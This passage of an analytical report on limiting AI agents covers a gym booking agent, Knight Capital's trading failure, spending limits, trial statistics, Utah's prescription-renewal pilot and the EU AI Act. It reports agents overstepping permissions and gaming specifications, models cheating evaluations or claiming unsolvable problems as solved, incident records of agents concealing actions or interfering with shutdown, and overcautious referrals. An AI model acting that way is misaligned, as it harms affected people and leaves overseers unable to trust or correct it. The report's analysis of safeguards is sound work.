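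An incident at an Australian gym complicates the scheme further. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD, 2026) described it in a notice on 11 August, the day after ABC News reported it. An AI assistant made unapproved changes in the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's explicit approval and could not reverse the removal.

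Staff at the gym could perhaps have put the customer back, if they knew about the removal and the customer's place in the queue. An agent can therefore have enough access to cause harm but not to repair it, and a company should look for such one-way permissions before it connects an agent. The customer had no part in the request. A spending limit would not have prevented the harm, because no money was involved.

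The directorate cites the incident as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective through a loophole that conflicts with the user's intention. It repeats its advice to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but most people would have called booking a gym class low-risk. The notice's other recommendation, that a person review the agent's actions, particularly where they may affect other users, fits the case better. The gym's software was also well placed to refuse the changes, and the directorate asks online services to prepare for agents that quickly find and exploit weaknesses.

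Backups can make a deletion reversible if the agent's login cannot reach them and somebody has tried restoring them. The hypothetical company could restore last night's supplier records to a spare machine every month and compare them with the live ones. After a deletion, it would still lose any changes made since the last copy, including about four new account numbers a day. If the agent had been corrupting records unnoticed for six weeks and the company kept copies for only 30 days, every copy would contain the corruption. Restoring a backup also would not recover money the company had already paid out.

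### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, long before language models could use tools, the US broker Knight Capital lost over $460 million after its automated share-trading software sent millions of unwanted orders to the market. The US securities regulator's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), describes the incident in detail. Knight consented to the order without admitting or denying its findings.

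Knight's order router, SMARS, divided customers' orders into smaller ones for the exchanges. It still contained code for a feature that Knight had stopped using in 2003. That feature had included a counter that stopped it from sending small orders once the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not retest the feature.

In July 2012 Knight installed new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme starting on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on the old feature. Knight installed the code on a few servers at a time, but a technician missed one of the eight. Nobody checked, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check. Installing it gradually gave little protection, because the orders that would set the flag did not arrive until the programme opened.

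On the morning of 1 August an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled", which referred to the old feature. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them. When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran the old feature without its counter and kept sending orders for shares that the customers had already received. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold short $3.15 billion more, and it lost more than $10 million a minute during the fault.

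Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Stopping the trading took far longer, because Knight had no procedure telling staff when to disconnect a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. One attempted repair was the standard one for a bad software release, going back to the previous version. The technicians removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then started running the old feature too, which multiplied the damage.

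### The market access rule

Knight already had a legal duty to prevent this. The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, and it began to apply in July 2011. The rule makes brokers with direct access to exchanges responsible for controls on the orders sent through their connections, including when customers direct their own trading. These controls must be "reasonably designed" to keep orders from reaching the market if they would exceed pre-set credit or capital limits, for each customer and for the firm as a whole. They must also catch erroneous orders, such as duplicates and orders of the wrong price or size. The broker must review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them every year.

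Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up, but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. If the position grew evenly, it would have passed that limit in about a second. Knight's main risk monitor displayed positions only after the trades, sent no automatic alerts and did not show the limits, so staff had to memorize them. It also lagged when trading was heavy. A separate control on the price of each order did not apply to orders received before the market opened, including the 212.

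Knight's own reviews found none of this. Its compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm met the rule. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its desks traded on leftover test data, and it made fixes only for that mistake. In March 2012 the chief executive signed a certificate stating that Knight had "processes" to comply, but the certificate did not state that the controls complied.

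Knight agreed to pay $12 million in what SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. The regulator had required an enforceable limit but learned only after the loss that Knight lacked one. A better test would have been to send the router an order above the limit and see whether it went through. The hypothetical company can test its bank's limit the same way by trying to pay itself £10,001.

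A second lesson is to compare what a system sends out with what it takes in. The SEC noted that Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Such a check doesn't require knowing why the software is misbehaving. For the payments agent, the equivalent would be an ordinary program that stops payments whenever the agent has paid more bills than the company has received.

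### From trading software to trading agents

Pre-trade limits also suit language-model agents, because a broker can refuse an oversized order whether a person, a script or a model produced it. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And Employee Share Plans* reports that more than 150,000 customers of the US broker Robinhood have opened accounts for trading by agents since May 2026, and a broker's limits can apply to orders from those accounts too.

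The protection is weaker when no independent party checks the agent's trades before they reach the market. In CNA's *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That's terrifying*, a hydrologist who had never traded describes building a system that trades around the clock, unsupervised, on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. An AI coding agent wrote the code, and risk management is one of the system's 50 modules. If that module failed, the only remaining safeguards would be any limits the exchanges impose. The payments agent would be in a similar position if it had written its own spending limit.

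The comparison with Knight is limited because language models fail differently. Knight's router repeated one mistake very quickly, so almost any count of its orders would have exposed it. A language model can make a different, plausible mistake each time and stay well within every limit. It can also try another route after a refusal, as the payments agent might by splitting a bill, which Knight's router could not do. Agents also face thieves who write invoices to deceive them, a kind of attack the router did not face.

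Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, warned of this kind of behaviour in 2026, saying that trading agents can "learn to cheat and learn to lie", or go "off-piste" (quoted in TechRadar). If an agent hides its actions, a fault could take much longer to detect, and the company could no longer rely on a half-hour estimate. A spending limit at the bank would still hold because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing the fault.

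Bailey wants to limit AI systems rather than exclude them. In an essay of 30 September, quoted by Dina (2026) in *'Not everybody always wins'*, he argued that society should keep the ability to intervene and to set and revise the boundaries within which AI systems operate. He would start with rigorous testing of new models and later turn the results into standards for the financial system. In a November interview with Politico, reported in Sabah's *BoE'den yapay zeka uyarısı* (2026), he compared the task to raising children, who need both chances to do things and limits.

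Limits on each firm also don't cover the harm that firms cause together. A thousand agents running on the same model may all sell at once on the same bad news, each within its own limit. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee examined how agents at different institutions might respond to similar information, and that the Bank warned they could amplify volatility. Committee member Jonathan Hall has also warned that trading agents could collude and threaten the supply of buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Only someone who can halt the whole market can cap that kind of loss, and Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading 'kill switches' to contain AI meltdowns* (2026) reports that the Bank is looking into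 such a halt.

### Harm that no limit can cap

A spending limit works because money can be lost a little at a time, so stopping early saves most of it. But if the payments agent emails a confidential price list to a competitor, that one message does nearly all the damage, and a limit of one email a day would allow it. Only a limit of zero helps, which in practice means that the agent never reads the list. Owners can replace some secrets, as Railway did when it invalidated its customers' old access tokens, but no one can replace a patient's medical history.

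Limits can prevent some bodily harm. A drug pump can enforce a maximum dose, whatever an agent requests. But a dose that is safe for most adults may kill a child, so a fixed maximum will be too high for some patients or too low for others. A hospital could still apply the loss bound to the number of patients affected instead of pounds lost. If an agent adjusts 40 patients' prescriptions a day and the harm takes two weeks to appear, up to 560 patients could be affected before anyone notices. Starting with two patients a day would cut that to 28, though the harm to each would be no smaller. Medicine accepts such risks in trials, where patients agree to them, but patients whose hospital simply installs an agent have not agreed.

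The case for exclusion is strongest where a single mistake can do all the damage, as in some medical work. There, supporters of bounded use have to show that some check or reviewer will stop nearly every bad action, without experimenting on patients. In payments, they can point to a spending limit that lets the company survive even if the model, the clerk and the payment rules all fail on the same day.

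Doctors also cause irreversible harm, so the risk of such harm is not enough by itself to justify excluding AI agents. But a hundred hospitals running the same model might all make the same error within a fortnight, before the first symptoms appear, whereas a hundred doctors seldom would.

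## How much evidence is enough

When a single mistake can cause the full harm, supporters of bounded use have to show that the limits almost never let a bad action through. The obvious evidence is a trial in which nothing goes wrong, and a short calculation gives the most such a trial can prove.

### The rule of three

Suppose the payments agent makes n payments with all its controls running, and none of them is wrong. Let p be the chance that any one payment is wrong. If the payments are independent, the chance of a faultless trial is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out every value of p that would have produced such a trial less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot rule out, the 95% upper bound, solves

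(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the company can rule out an error rate above 1% after 300 faultless payments, which is less than a day's work. The agent's error rate without controls is 1%. To rule out a rate above one in 10,000, the company needs about 30,000 faultless payments, or 75 working days. Even then, the agent could be making ten wrong payments a year.

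A trial this strict fails many good agents. One that got one payment in 10,000 wrong would finish the trial without an error only 5% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need an error rate of about one in 285,000. The company could allow one wrong payment and run a longer trial. The bound is then about 4.7/n, so the trial needs 47,400 payments, or 119 working days. The company has to set the allowance before the trial starts, because extending the trial after every error makes it easier for a bad agent to pass.

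The rule also assumes that the company notices every wrong payment. If reviewers catch only a share c of the errors, the upper bound on p rises to 3/(c × n). If they catch a quarter, 30,000 payments with no detected errors rule out only error rates above one in 2,500. Waiting a month or two for suppliers to complain would reveal many of the missed errors, though a supplier who was paid twice may not report it.

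Errors that come in clusters weaken the evidence too. Suppose the company has 500 suppliers, and the agent reads each supplier's invoices either always correctly or always wrongly. The 30,000 payments then amount to only 500 trials, and the agent might still misread the invoices of one new supplier in 170.

### When the model or the task changes

If the model's developer replaces the model on day 76, the company's clean 75-day record is evidence about software it no longer uses. The company may not know about the change, since *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) lists silent changes by the model's provider among the failures specific to agents. The company can ask for a fixed version of the model. When it has to change models, it can run the saved invoices through the new one with a simulated bank, which takes far less than 75 days. This recovers much of the evidence about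 ordinary invoices but very little about how the new model handles a thief who tries new wording.

Agents can reach different conclusions from the same data when the task description changes. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) had four agents analyse invented data in 1,800 runs. In the medical task, the agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer. The 20,000 patient records in each data set stayed the same, but the description named the exposure as alcohol, an unspecified "X" or a COVID-19 vaccine. Yang had built a harmful effect into the data, and the agents were most likely to find it for alcohol and least likely for the vaccine, in line with beliefs Yang had measured beforehand. Tasks on election fraud and military forecasts showed the same pattern. Giving the agents less choice of method in the medical task reduced the differences but did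 not eliminate them.

A bounded workflow should be less prone to this, because matching an invoice to an order leaves little room for interpretation. But the payments agent has to judge whether an explanation for a new account number is plausible, and it might accept the same explanation more readily from a supplier in Denmark than from one in Nigeria. The company can test for this by changing only the supplier's name and country on old invoices.

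### Failure rates too low to test

No trial could show that the agent in the earlier example has at most a one-in-100-million chance per invoice of emptying the company's account. That would take 300 million faultless payments, or about 3,000 years of the company's invoices.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, examined this problem for software such as airliners' flight controls, where the target was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. A billion hours is about 114,000 years. They showed that testing cannot support such a claim, and that the other evidence then available, such as the quality of the development process, could not close the gap. Their reasoning gives a useful rule for shorter trials as well. Someone who has watched a system run for time t without a failure, and knows nothing else about it,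 should put the chance of a further time x without failure at

t / (t + x)

After 75 days without an error, the chance of another 75 is only one half. The company could be 99% confident that about the next 300 payments, less than one day's work, would also be free of errors.

This is a strong argument for exclusion wherever safety depends on the model itself failing less than once in many millions of actions. It is weaker where a fixed limit prevents the worst outcome, because the trial then only has to measure the ordinary errors still possible under the limit.

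### Why layers cannot simply be multiplied

Companies often argue that several modest controls add up to a very safe system. If the matching rule and the clerk each miss one error in 100, multiplying the rates gives a combined miss rate of one in 10,000. The payments agent makes about 1,000 errors a year before controls, so by that calculation one would get through every ten years.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors that pass the first control are no harder for the second to catch than other errors. Suppose a tenth of the matching rule's misses involve a delivery note that the warehouse signed without opening the boxes. The clerk relies on the same note and approves them all. Of 10,000 errors, 100 pass the rule. The clerk misses ten of those because of the note, and 1% of the other 90. Nearly 11 get through, or about one in 920, so the company has about one bad payment a year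 instead of one a decade.

In general, if the first control misses a share m₁, a share s of those misses always passes the second control, and the second misses a share m₂ of the others, the share that gets through both is

m₁ × (s + (1 − s) × m₂)

| Misses of the first control that always pass the second (s) | Other errors that the second control misses (m₂) | Errors that pass both, if m₁ is 1% |
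|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10% | 1% | About 1 in 920 |
| 10% | 0.1% | About 1 in 990 |
| 1% | 1% | About 1 in 5,000 |

Making the clerk ten times more careful hardly helps, because the shared blind spot sets a floor of one in 1,000. Removing most of the blind spot helps far more, and the company could do that by having someone open a few boxes or having the clerk phone the warehouse.

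In Anthropic's test of approval prompts, human testers refused 13.6% of all the dangerous commands. If people and the automated check had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, but they refused six. The commands that the check missed were apparently also harder for people to recognise, though the numbers are small.

A company can estimate how often its two controls miss the same error by planting errors and recording which ones pass both. It needs about 3,000 planted errors, none of which pass both controls, to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. The estimate is less reliable for theft, because thieves look for invoices that pass both controls. Controls that use different information are less likely to miss the same errors. The bank's spending limit, for example, does not depend on the text of the invoice or the delivery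 note.

### What current tests measure

Published tests of models seldom resemble a payments trial, but they can show which errors to look for. For example, Rabanser and colleagues found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. Because a supplier sends many similar invoices, a trial that includes each kind only once will understate how many kinds the agent eventually gets wrong.

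An average can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose a trial includes equal numbers of 25 kinds of invoice. An agent that got 20% of one kind wrong and made no errors on the other 24 would have an average error rate of 0.8%. The company should count errors separately for each kind, particularly where no fixed check would catch them.

A model that cheats can invalidate a trial. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations and warns that a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the test. An invoice trial that relied on the agent's own reports would have this flaw, so the company should count errors using the bank's statement and the suppliers' accounts.

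*Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it* (2026) pairs solvable engineering problems with flawed versions that have no valid solution. It finds that models may recognise the flaw and still report the problem as solved, a related fault that is especially relevant to invoices that match no order. The study also shows how little a small test can settle. Claude Opus 5 solved 29 of the sound problems and Opus 4.8 solved 25, and a second round about a day later gave similar scores of 28 and 24. But the two models differed on only eight problems in the second round, so the gap between them could easily be due to chance.

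### What incident lists can show

Some people look for evidence in real incidents instead of tests. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database has recorded 30 incidents involving autonomous agents since 2022, including deleted databases, cyber intrusions, unauthorised financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list kept by the testing organisation METR, has 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against the user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to avoid detection or conceal its actions.

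The totals depend heavily on what the compilers count. A study of failed interactions between people and agents, mentioned earlier, sorted 695 incidents. ITWeb reports that OpenAI disclosed 53 cases of agents uploading users' images to outside platforms. A compiler could count these as one entry or as 53.

None of these lists can provide a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out or what share of the failures became public. If k is the number of listed incidents, N the number of tasks and d the share of incidents that reach the list, the rate is

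k / (N × d)

Thirty public incidents are equally consistent with a failure rate of 300 per million tasks, if agents did 10 million tasks and one failure in 100 became public, and with a rate of three per billion, if agents did 10 billion tasks and every failure became public. A growing list of incidents could mean more dangerous agents, more use or more people reporting failures.

Incident lists are good evidence that a kind of failure is possible, and a company can use them as a source of test cases. It could check which of its own limits would have stopped each of the 30 incidents. To estimate how often agents fail, it also needs to know how many times they were used, and one advantage of a supervised pilot is that it can record this.

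### Utah's prescription renewals

In January 2026, Utah began letting an AI system made by Doctronic renew existing prescriptions. State and federal laws technically do not allow this, but Utah waived its requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration signalled that it would not intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The contract, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 and covers 12 months, but either side can end it at any time.

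A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares this with a national record of prescriptions, then asks about the drug's effects, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness. It either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It may not start a treatment or change a dose, and it may renew only drugs on a fixed list. The list had about 190 drugs and excluded controlled substances, injections and drugs that require routine laboratory tests, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026).

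The agreement widened the system's authority in three stages. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes a similar plan that Utah later used for an app that prescribes acne creams. The percentages in the table come from applying the rule of three to all patients up to that stage. This generously assumes that physicians find no harmful prescriptions and don't overlook any.

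| Physician's role | Prescription renewals, as signed | Acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews each one before it reaches the pharmacy | First 250 patients (harm rate below 1.2%) | First 100 patients (below 3%) |
| Reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients (below 0.24%) | Next 400 patients (below 0.6%) |
| Checks a monthly sample | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

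If one renewal in 1,000 were seriously harmful, 250 patients would include no such case 78% of the time, and all 1,250 would include none 29% of the time. The early stages can therefore expose a system that is often wrong, but they include too few patients to establish that serious harm is rare. The monthly samples are even worse at detecting a sudden change. If the system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and a model update makes 2% of them harmful, a 5% sample would contain none of the 20 harmful renewals in more than a third of months.

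The agreement required Doctronic to report measures such as how often physicians agreed with the system, but set no pass marks for them. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, Doctronic now needs 250 prescriptions in each group of medications before that group can advance, and the office must approve the move. Under the old rule, 250 renewals of mostly blood pressure pills could have opened the second stage for blood thinners. For its newer treatment pilots, the office requires at least 95% agreement with physicians and no case in which the system continued when it should have stopped.

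### Objections and early results

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every refill requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. State officials refused because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal (Utah Department of Commerce, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns*, 2026). That answered the board's concern about the first stage but not about later stages, in which the system sends renewals before a physician sees them. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, also objected to treating renewals as low-risk administrative work, and the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards.

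Criticism led to changes before the pilot's own data did. After members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards raised concerns about particular drugs, the office's memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, and requiring screening questions and physician visits for several others. The state has since removed flecainide and butalbital, a headache drug. Clinicians had reviewed the original drug list before launch, but even this fixed outer limit needed correction by people who had not helped write it.

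The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic's analysis rated the risk in cases where physicians and the system had disagreed as minor to moderate at worst. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found potential weaknesses. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits, most of which it planned to measure in later stages.

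Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved in 97% of cases. The system referred the remaining 28% of requests to a physician, who considered 31% of those referrals overly cautious.

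These figures are encouraging but limited. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The 97% figure is lenient because it counts a renewal as approved if either of two physicians approved it. In the other 3% of recommended renewals, neither physician was satisfied with the information the system had gathered. In the second stage, such renewals would reach the pharmacy before any physician looked at them. Measuring agreement also misses mistakes that the physician and the system both make, which tests with planted errors could reveal.

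Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious referrals. The existing record covers the system before tuning, so the company would need new evidence for the cases the change affects. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the Stanford professor Michelle Mello warns of similar "scope creep", where a vendor makes significant changes after approval without the scrutiny the original system received. According to the state's data sheet, quoted in the same article, the office welcomes overcaution in a new system and is not rushing to reduce it.

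### Who should have to prove it

People in the same jobs rarely face tests this strict. A clerk who pays 75 invoices a day would need 400 working days to make 30,000 payments, and at an error rate of 0.4% would get about 120 wrong. Almost any clerk would fail a test that required 30,000 payments without an error.

Utah's office makes this argument about medicine in its memorandum. Critics wanted Doctronic to have each patient's full medical record before renewing a prescription. The office replied that many channels run by people work without one. In Utah, a pharmacist can give an emergency refill of most current medicines based on the pharmacy's own records. The office recommended encouraging access to the full record but not requiring it, partly because an estimated 22% of adults in the state have no primary care provider. Refusing renewals can also harm patients. Researchers associate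 about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States with patients not taking their medicines, though nobody knows how many of these a renewal system could prevent.

The office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, but an exchange of text messages provides neither safeguard. A patient's history matters most in long-term treatment. Employers and regulators have other evidence about people, including qualifications, references and years of supervised practice. A fault in a widely used model can affect all its users at once, unlike one clerk's bad habit.

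For ordinary, recoverable errors, a fair test is whether the agent makes fewer errors than the people it would replace. This takes much less evidence than showing that it makes at most one wrong payment in 10,000. If the payments agent and its controls made eight errors in 4,000 payments, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be about 0.36%, below the clerks' 0.4%. Ten working days of payments could be enough, if the company waits for complaints to come in before counting errors. If the harm is irreversible or one fault could affect many customers, matching the clerks' average is too low a standard, because the average does not measure how bad the worst day could be.

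The company that wants to give an agent more authority should bear the burden of proof, because it collects the savings and holds the records, while suppliers or patients may bear the losses. The amount of proof should rise with the harm that remains possible after fixed limits. The Utah office says it follows this approach, asking for more evidence where a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, goes further. According to HealthDay, he told the Los Angeles Times that AI tools practising medicine alone must meet the same very high standards as people, and that he does not think they can.

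Supporters of exclusion should in turn say what evidence would change their minds. The Five Eyes agencies have not said what evidence would justify moving beyond low-risk tasks. Utah's 250 prescriptions per medication group may be too few, but critics can calculate how strong that evidence is and argue for a larger number.

The company should not be the only judge of its own evidence. AgentStripes, the scheme by Naik and colleagues, rates 40 capabilities of an agent and separately grades the evidence for each, from documentation up to independent testing. It then gives the agent an overall level from zero to seven stripes. To earn more than two, an agent must show its safety behaviour in actual runs. Naik and colleagues have not yet validated the levels, but they applied the scheme to the code and documents of 30 public agents. AI judges that assessed the same evidence twice gave 27 of the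 30 agents the same level both times. When the judges were given different evidence, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. A company that chose which files to show could therefore influence its own rating, so an outside assessor should choose the invoices, plant the errors and count the payments on the bank's statement.

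## What laws and supervisors require

The EU's AI Act is the fullest attempt so far to allow AI to do serious work under conditions. But if the hypothetical company operated in the EU, the Act would not class its payments agent as high-risk or require the company to bring in an outside assessor for it.

### Which agents the AI Act covers

The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring, and sets conditions on a longer list of uses it calls high-risk. Annex III lists those uses in eight areas, including recruitment, credit, education and law enforcement. AI that serves as a safety component of a product such as a medical device can also be high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that high-risk uses remain legal if the system meets the requirements.

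*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common agents by the rules they trigger. An agent that screens job applications is high-risk. An agent that reads invoices, matches them to orders and triggers payments is not, unless it also judges creditworthiness. So the strictest conditions apply to software that ranks twenty CVs but not to software that pays out £1 million a day. The high-risk class exists to protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and a company that pays the wrong supplier mostly harms itself. The Five Eyes agencies care more about security, and a plain reading of their advice would rule out the payments agent.

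The AI Act has no special rules for agents. According to the European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the Act's definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models already cover them, though the Commission calls its thinking on agents "only preliminary". Since 2 August 2026, people who interact with an AI system, including the payments agent, must be able to learn that they are doing so. Nannini and colleagues think this duty also covers people who receive an agent's emails. On that reading, the printing firm's bookkeeper should find out that an AI is asking about the new account number.

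A small change of task could move the agent into the high-risk class. Suppose the company lets it decide which self-employed tradespeople to pay in advance, after reading their personal bank statements. That comes close to scoring the credit of individuals, which Annex III lists. The Commission's draft counts self-employed people as individuals and excludes systems that assess only companies. If the company had bought the agent as an invoice tool, this change would also make the company the system's provider. The Act places most duties on providers, defined as those who develop a system and put it on the market, and fewer on deployers, who only use one.

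Under the draft, a company can't take a system out of the high-risk class by having a clerk approve each advance, because the class depends on the system's purpose. This rule is sensible because reviewers rarely refuse anything. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems anyway. A clerk's involvement can help show that the AI does only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which may exempt the system, but one that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption.

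Splitting the work among several agents doesn't help either. One agent might collect the bank statements, another calculate a score and a third write the recommendation. If their joint output materially influences the decision, regulators would assess them as a single system. An agent that only booked phone calls with the applicants could stay outside that system if it was separable.

The European Commission says that a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't keep a system from being classed as high-risk if the provider's marketing promotes high-risk uses. It would also treat a system as high-risk if the provider presents it as broadly useful, doesn't consistently rule out high-risk uses, and could foresee them. Read strictly, this could cover many general-purpose agents advertised for any office task.

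The draft isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reports that it had not done so by 20 November.

### Four duties, applied to an agent

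Article 9 requires the provider to manage risk throughout the system's life by identifying foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reducing them until the residual risk is acceptable. For an agent, Nannini and colleagues take this to include deciding which actions need a person and which the agent may take alone. The Act doesn't set an acceptable error rate. The provider of the advances agent would have to decide whether wrongly refusing one plumber in 200 was acceptable, and defend that figure to a regulator.

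Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically, so that people can trace its behaviour after it goes on sale. It does not require anyone other than the system to keep the record, so a log that the agent's own harness writes could satisfy the article, even though such a log can hide omissions.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, monitor it, and intervene or interrupt it. Nannini and colleagues point out that this doesn't mean approving every action in advance. Reviewing actions afterwards is enough if the remaining risk is acceptable, but the agent has to wait for confirmation when an action can't be undone and the risk is too high. They suggest holding back only the steps that depend on the answer. For example, the agent could wait for a clerk's decision about one plumber and carry on with everyone else's invoices.

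They also argue that oversight has to work from outside the model. A language model learns from text with many examples of people and organisations avoiding supervision, and later training may reward it for getting around a check. Instructions can't reliably remove these tendencies.

Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Nannini and colleagues read it as requiring least privilege, enforced outside the model, so that an agent that summarises email can only read the inbox. The article requires resilience against outsiders who try to misuse the system, but it doesn't prescribe this design. If regulators adopt this reading, a high-risk agent whose limits exist only in its prompt will break the law.

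Providers have little official help in meeting these requirements. The Act presumes that a system complies if it follows certain European standards, but only one of them existed by October 2026, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated that month. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that following this standard, which covers the provider's quality management, creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, so it does not settle what Articles 9, 12, 14 and 15 require.

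Lawmakers postponed the duties partly because the standards were delayed. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to Legal 500, these dates are fixed even if the standards are late again.

The Act will apply to systems already in use by then only if their design changes significantly after that date, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. A lender could put a credit agent into service in November 2027 and stay outside the high-risk rules for years. If swapping the agent's model counted as a significant change, the lender would have a reason to keep an old model after a safer one came out.

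### Agents that drift

Some agents may be unable to meet these duties. Nannini and colleagues conclude that a high-risk agent cannot legally be sold in the EU if its behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced. If they are right, the Act excludes these agents even though it does not explicitly ban them.

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must show that it meets the requirements, a step called conformity assessment. For most uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, the provider does this itself. The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which is a change that the original assessment didn't foresee and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. This rule works well for ordinary software, which changes when somebody edits it.

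An agent's behaviour can change as it works. Nannini and colleagues see no difficulty when it picks from a documented list of tools or looks up documents, because the provider can test that behaviour in advance. If the model keeps learning from its work, the change may well be a substantial modification unless the provider planned for it. The hardest case is an agent that builds up memories over months, finds new ways to combine its tools, or takes on undocumented tasks. If the provider can't distinguish such a shift from the model's ordinary randomness, it doesn't know whether its assessment still holds. Nannini and colleagues argue that the provider therefore can't show that its oversight, logging and accuracy comply.

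Suppose the advances agent refused 10% of requests during its assessment. One month it receives 200 requests and refuses 28, when 20 would be typical. An unchanged agent with similar applicants would refuse 28 or more in about 4% of months. The provider cannot tell from the count alone whether the agent has changed, the applicants have, or neither.

If the provider has saved the agent as assessed, including its model, memory, tools and rules, it can run the saved and current versions several times on the same 200 requests. If the saved version refuses about 20 each time and the current one about 28, the agent has changed. Nannini and colleagues similarly propose that providers save the agent's state at regular intervals, compare its behaviour with that of the assessed version, set thresholds that trigger a new assessment, and record how they decide whether a change is substantial.

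Their conclusion needs qualifying. They wrote in April 2026 that the requirements were already binding, but the July amendment has postponed them to the end of 2027 at the earliest. Until then, these articles don't keep any agent off the market.

The argument also depends heavily on the word "untraceable". An agent with a fixed model, a fixed list of tools and no memory between jobs can't drift much, and its provider can easily save a copy. The argument excludes agents that keep unrecorded memories, a design restriction that most developers could meet at some cost.

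The legal reasoning can also be challenged. The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", and a substantial modification is a change to the system. If only the applicants have changed, a provider could reasonably argue that the system has not been modified. A regulator might accept monitoring that catches large shifts but misses small ones, since Article 14 requires oversight that is appropriate and proportionate.

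The argument is strongest for systems made of several agents. Nannini and colleagues report that researchers have almost no validated methods for evaluating how such systems behave, so even a careful provider would struggle to define normal behaviour. Limits outside the model help only partly. An execution check can stop the advances agent from using a new tool, but it won't detect that the agent has begun to refuse more plumbers from one district, because the agent is allowed to refuse.

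### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore has issued voluntary guidance on AI agents instead of legislating. IMDA, the government agency that oversees the country's digital and media industries, published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. A company that follows the framework remains legally responsible for what its agent does.

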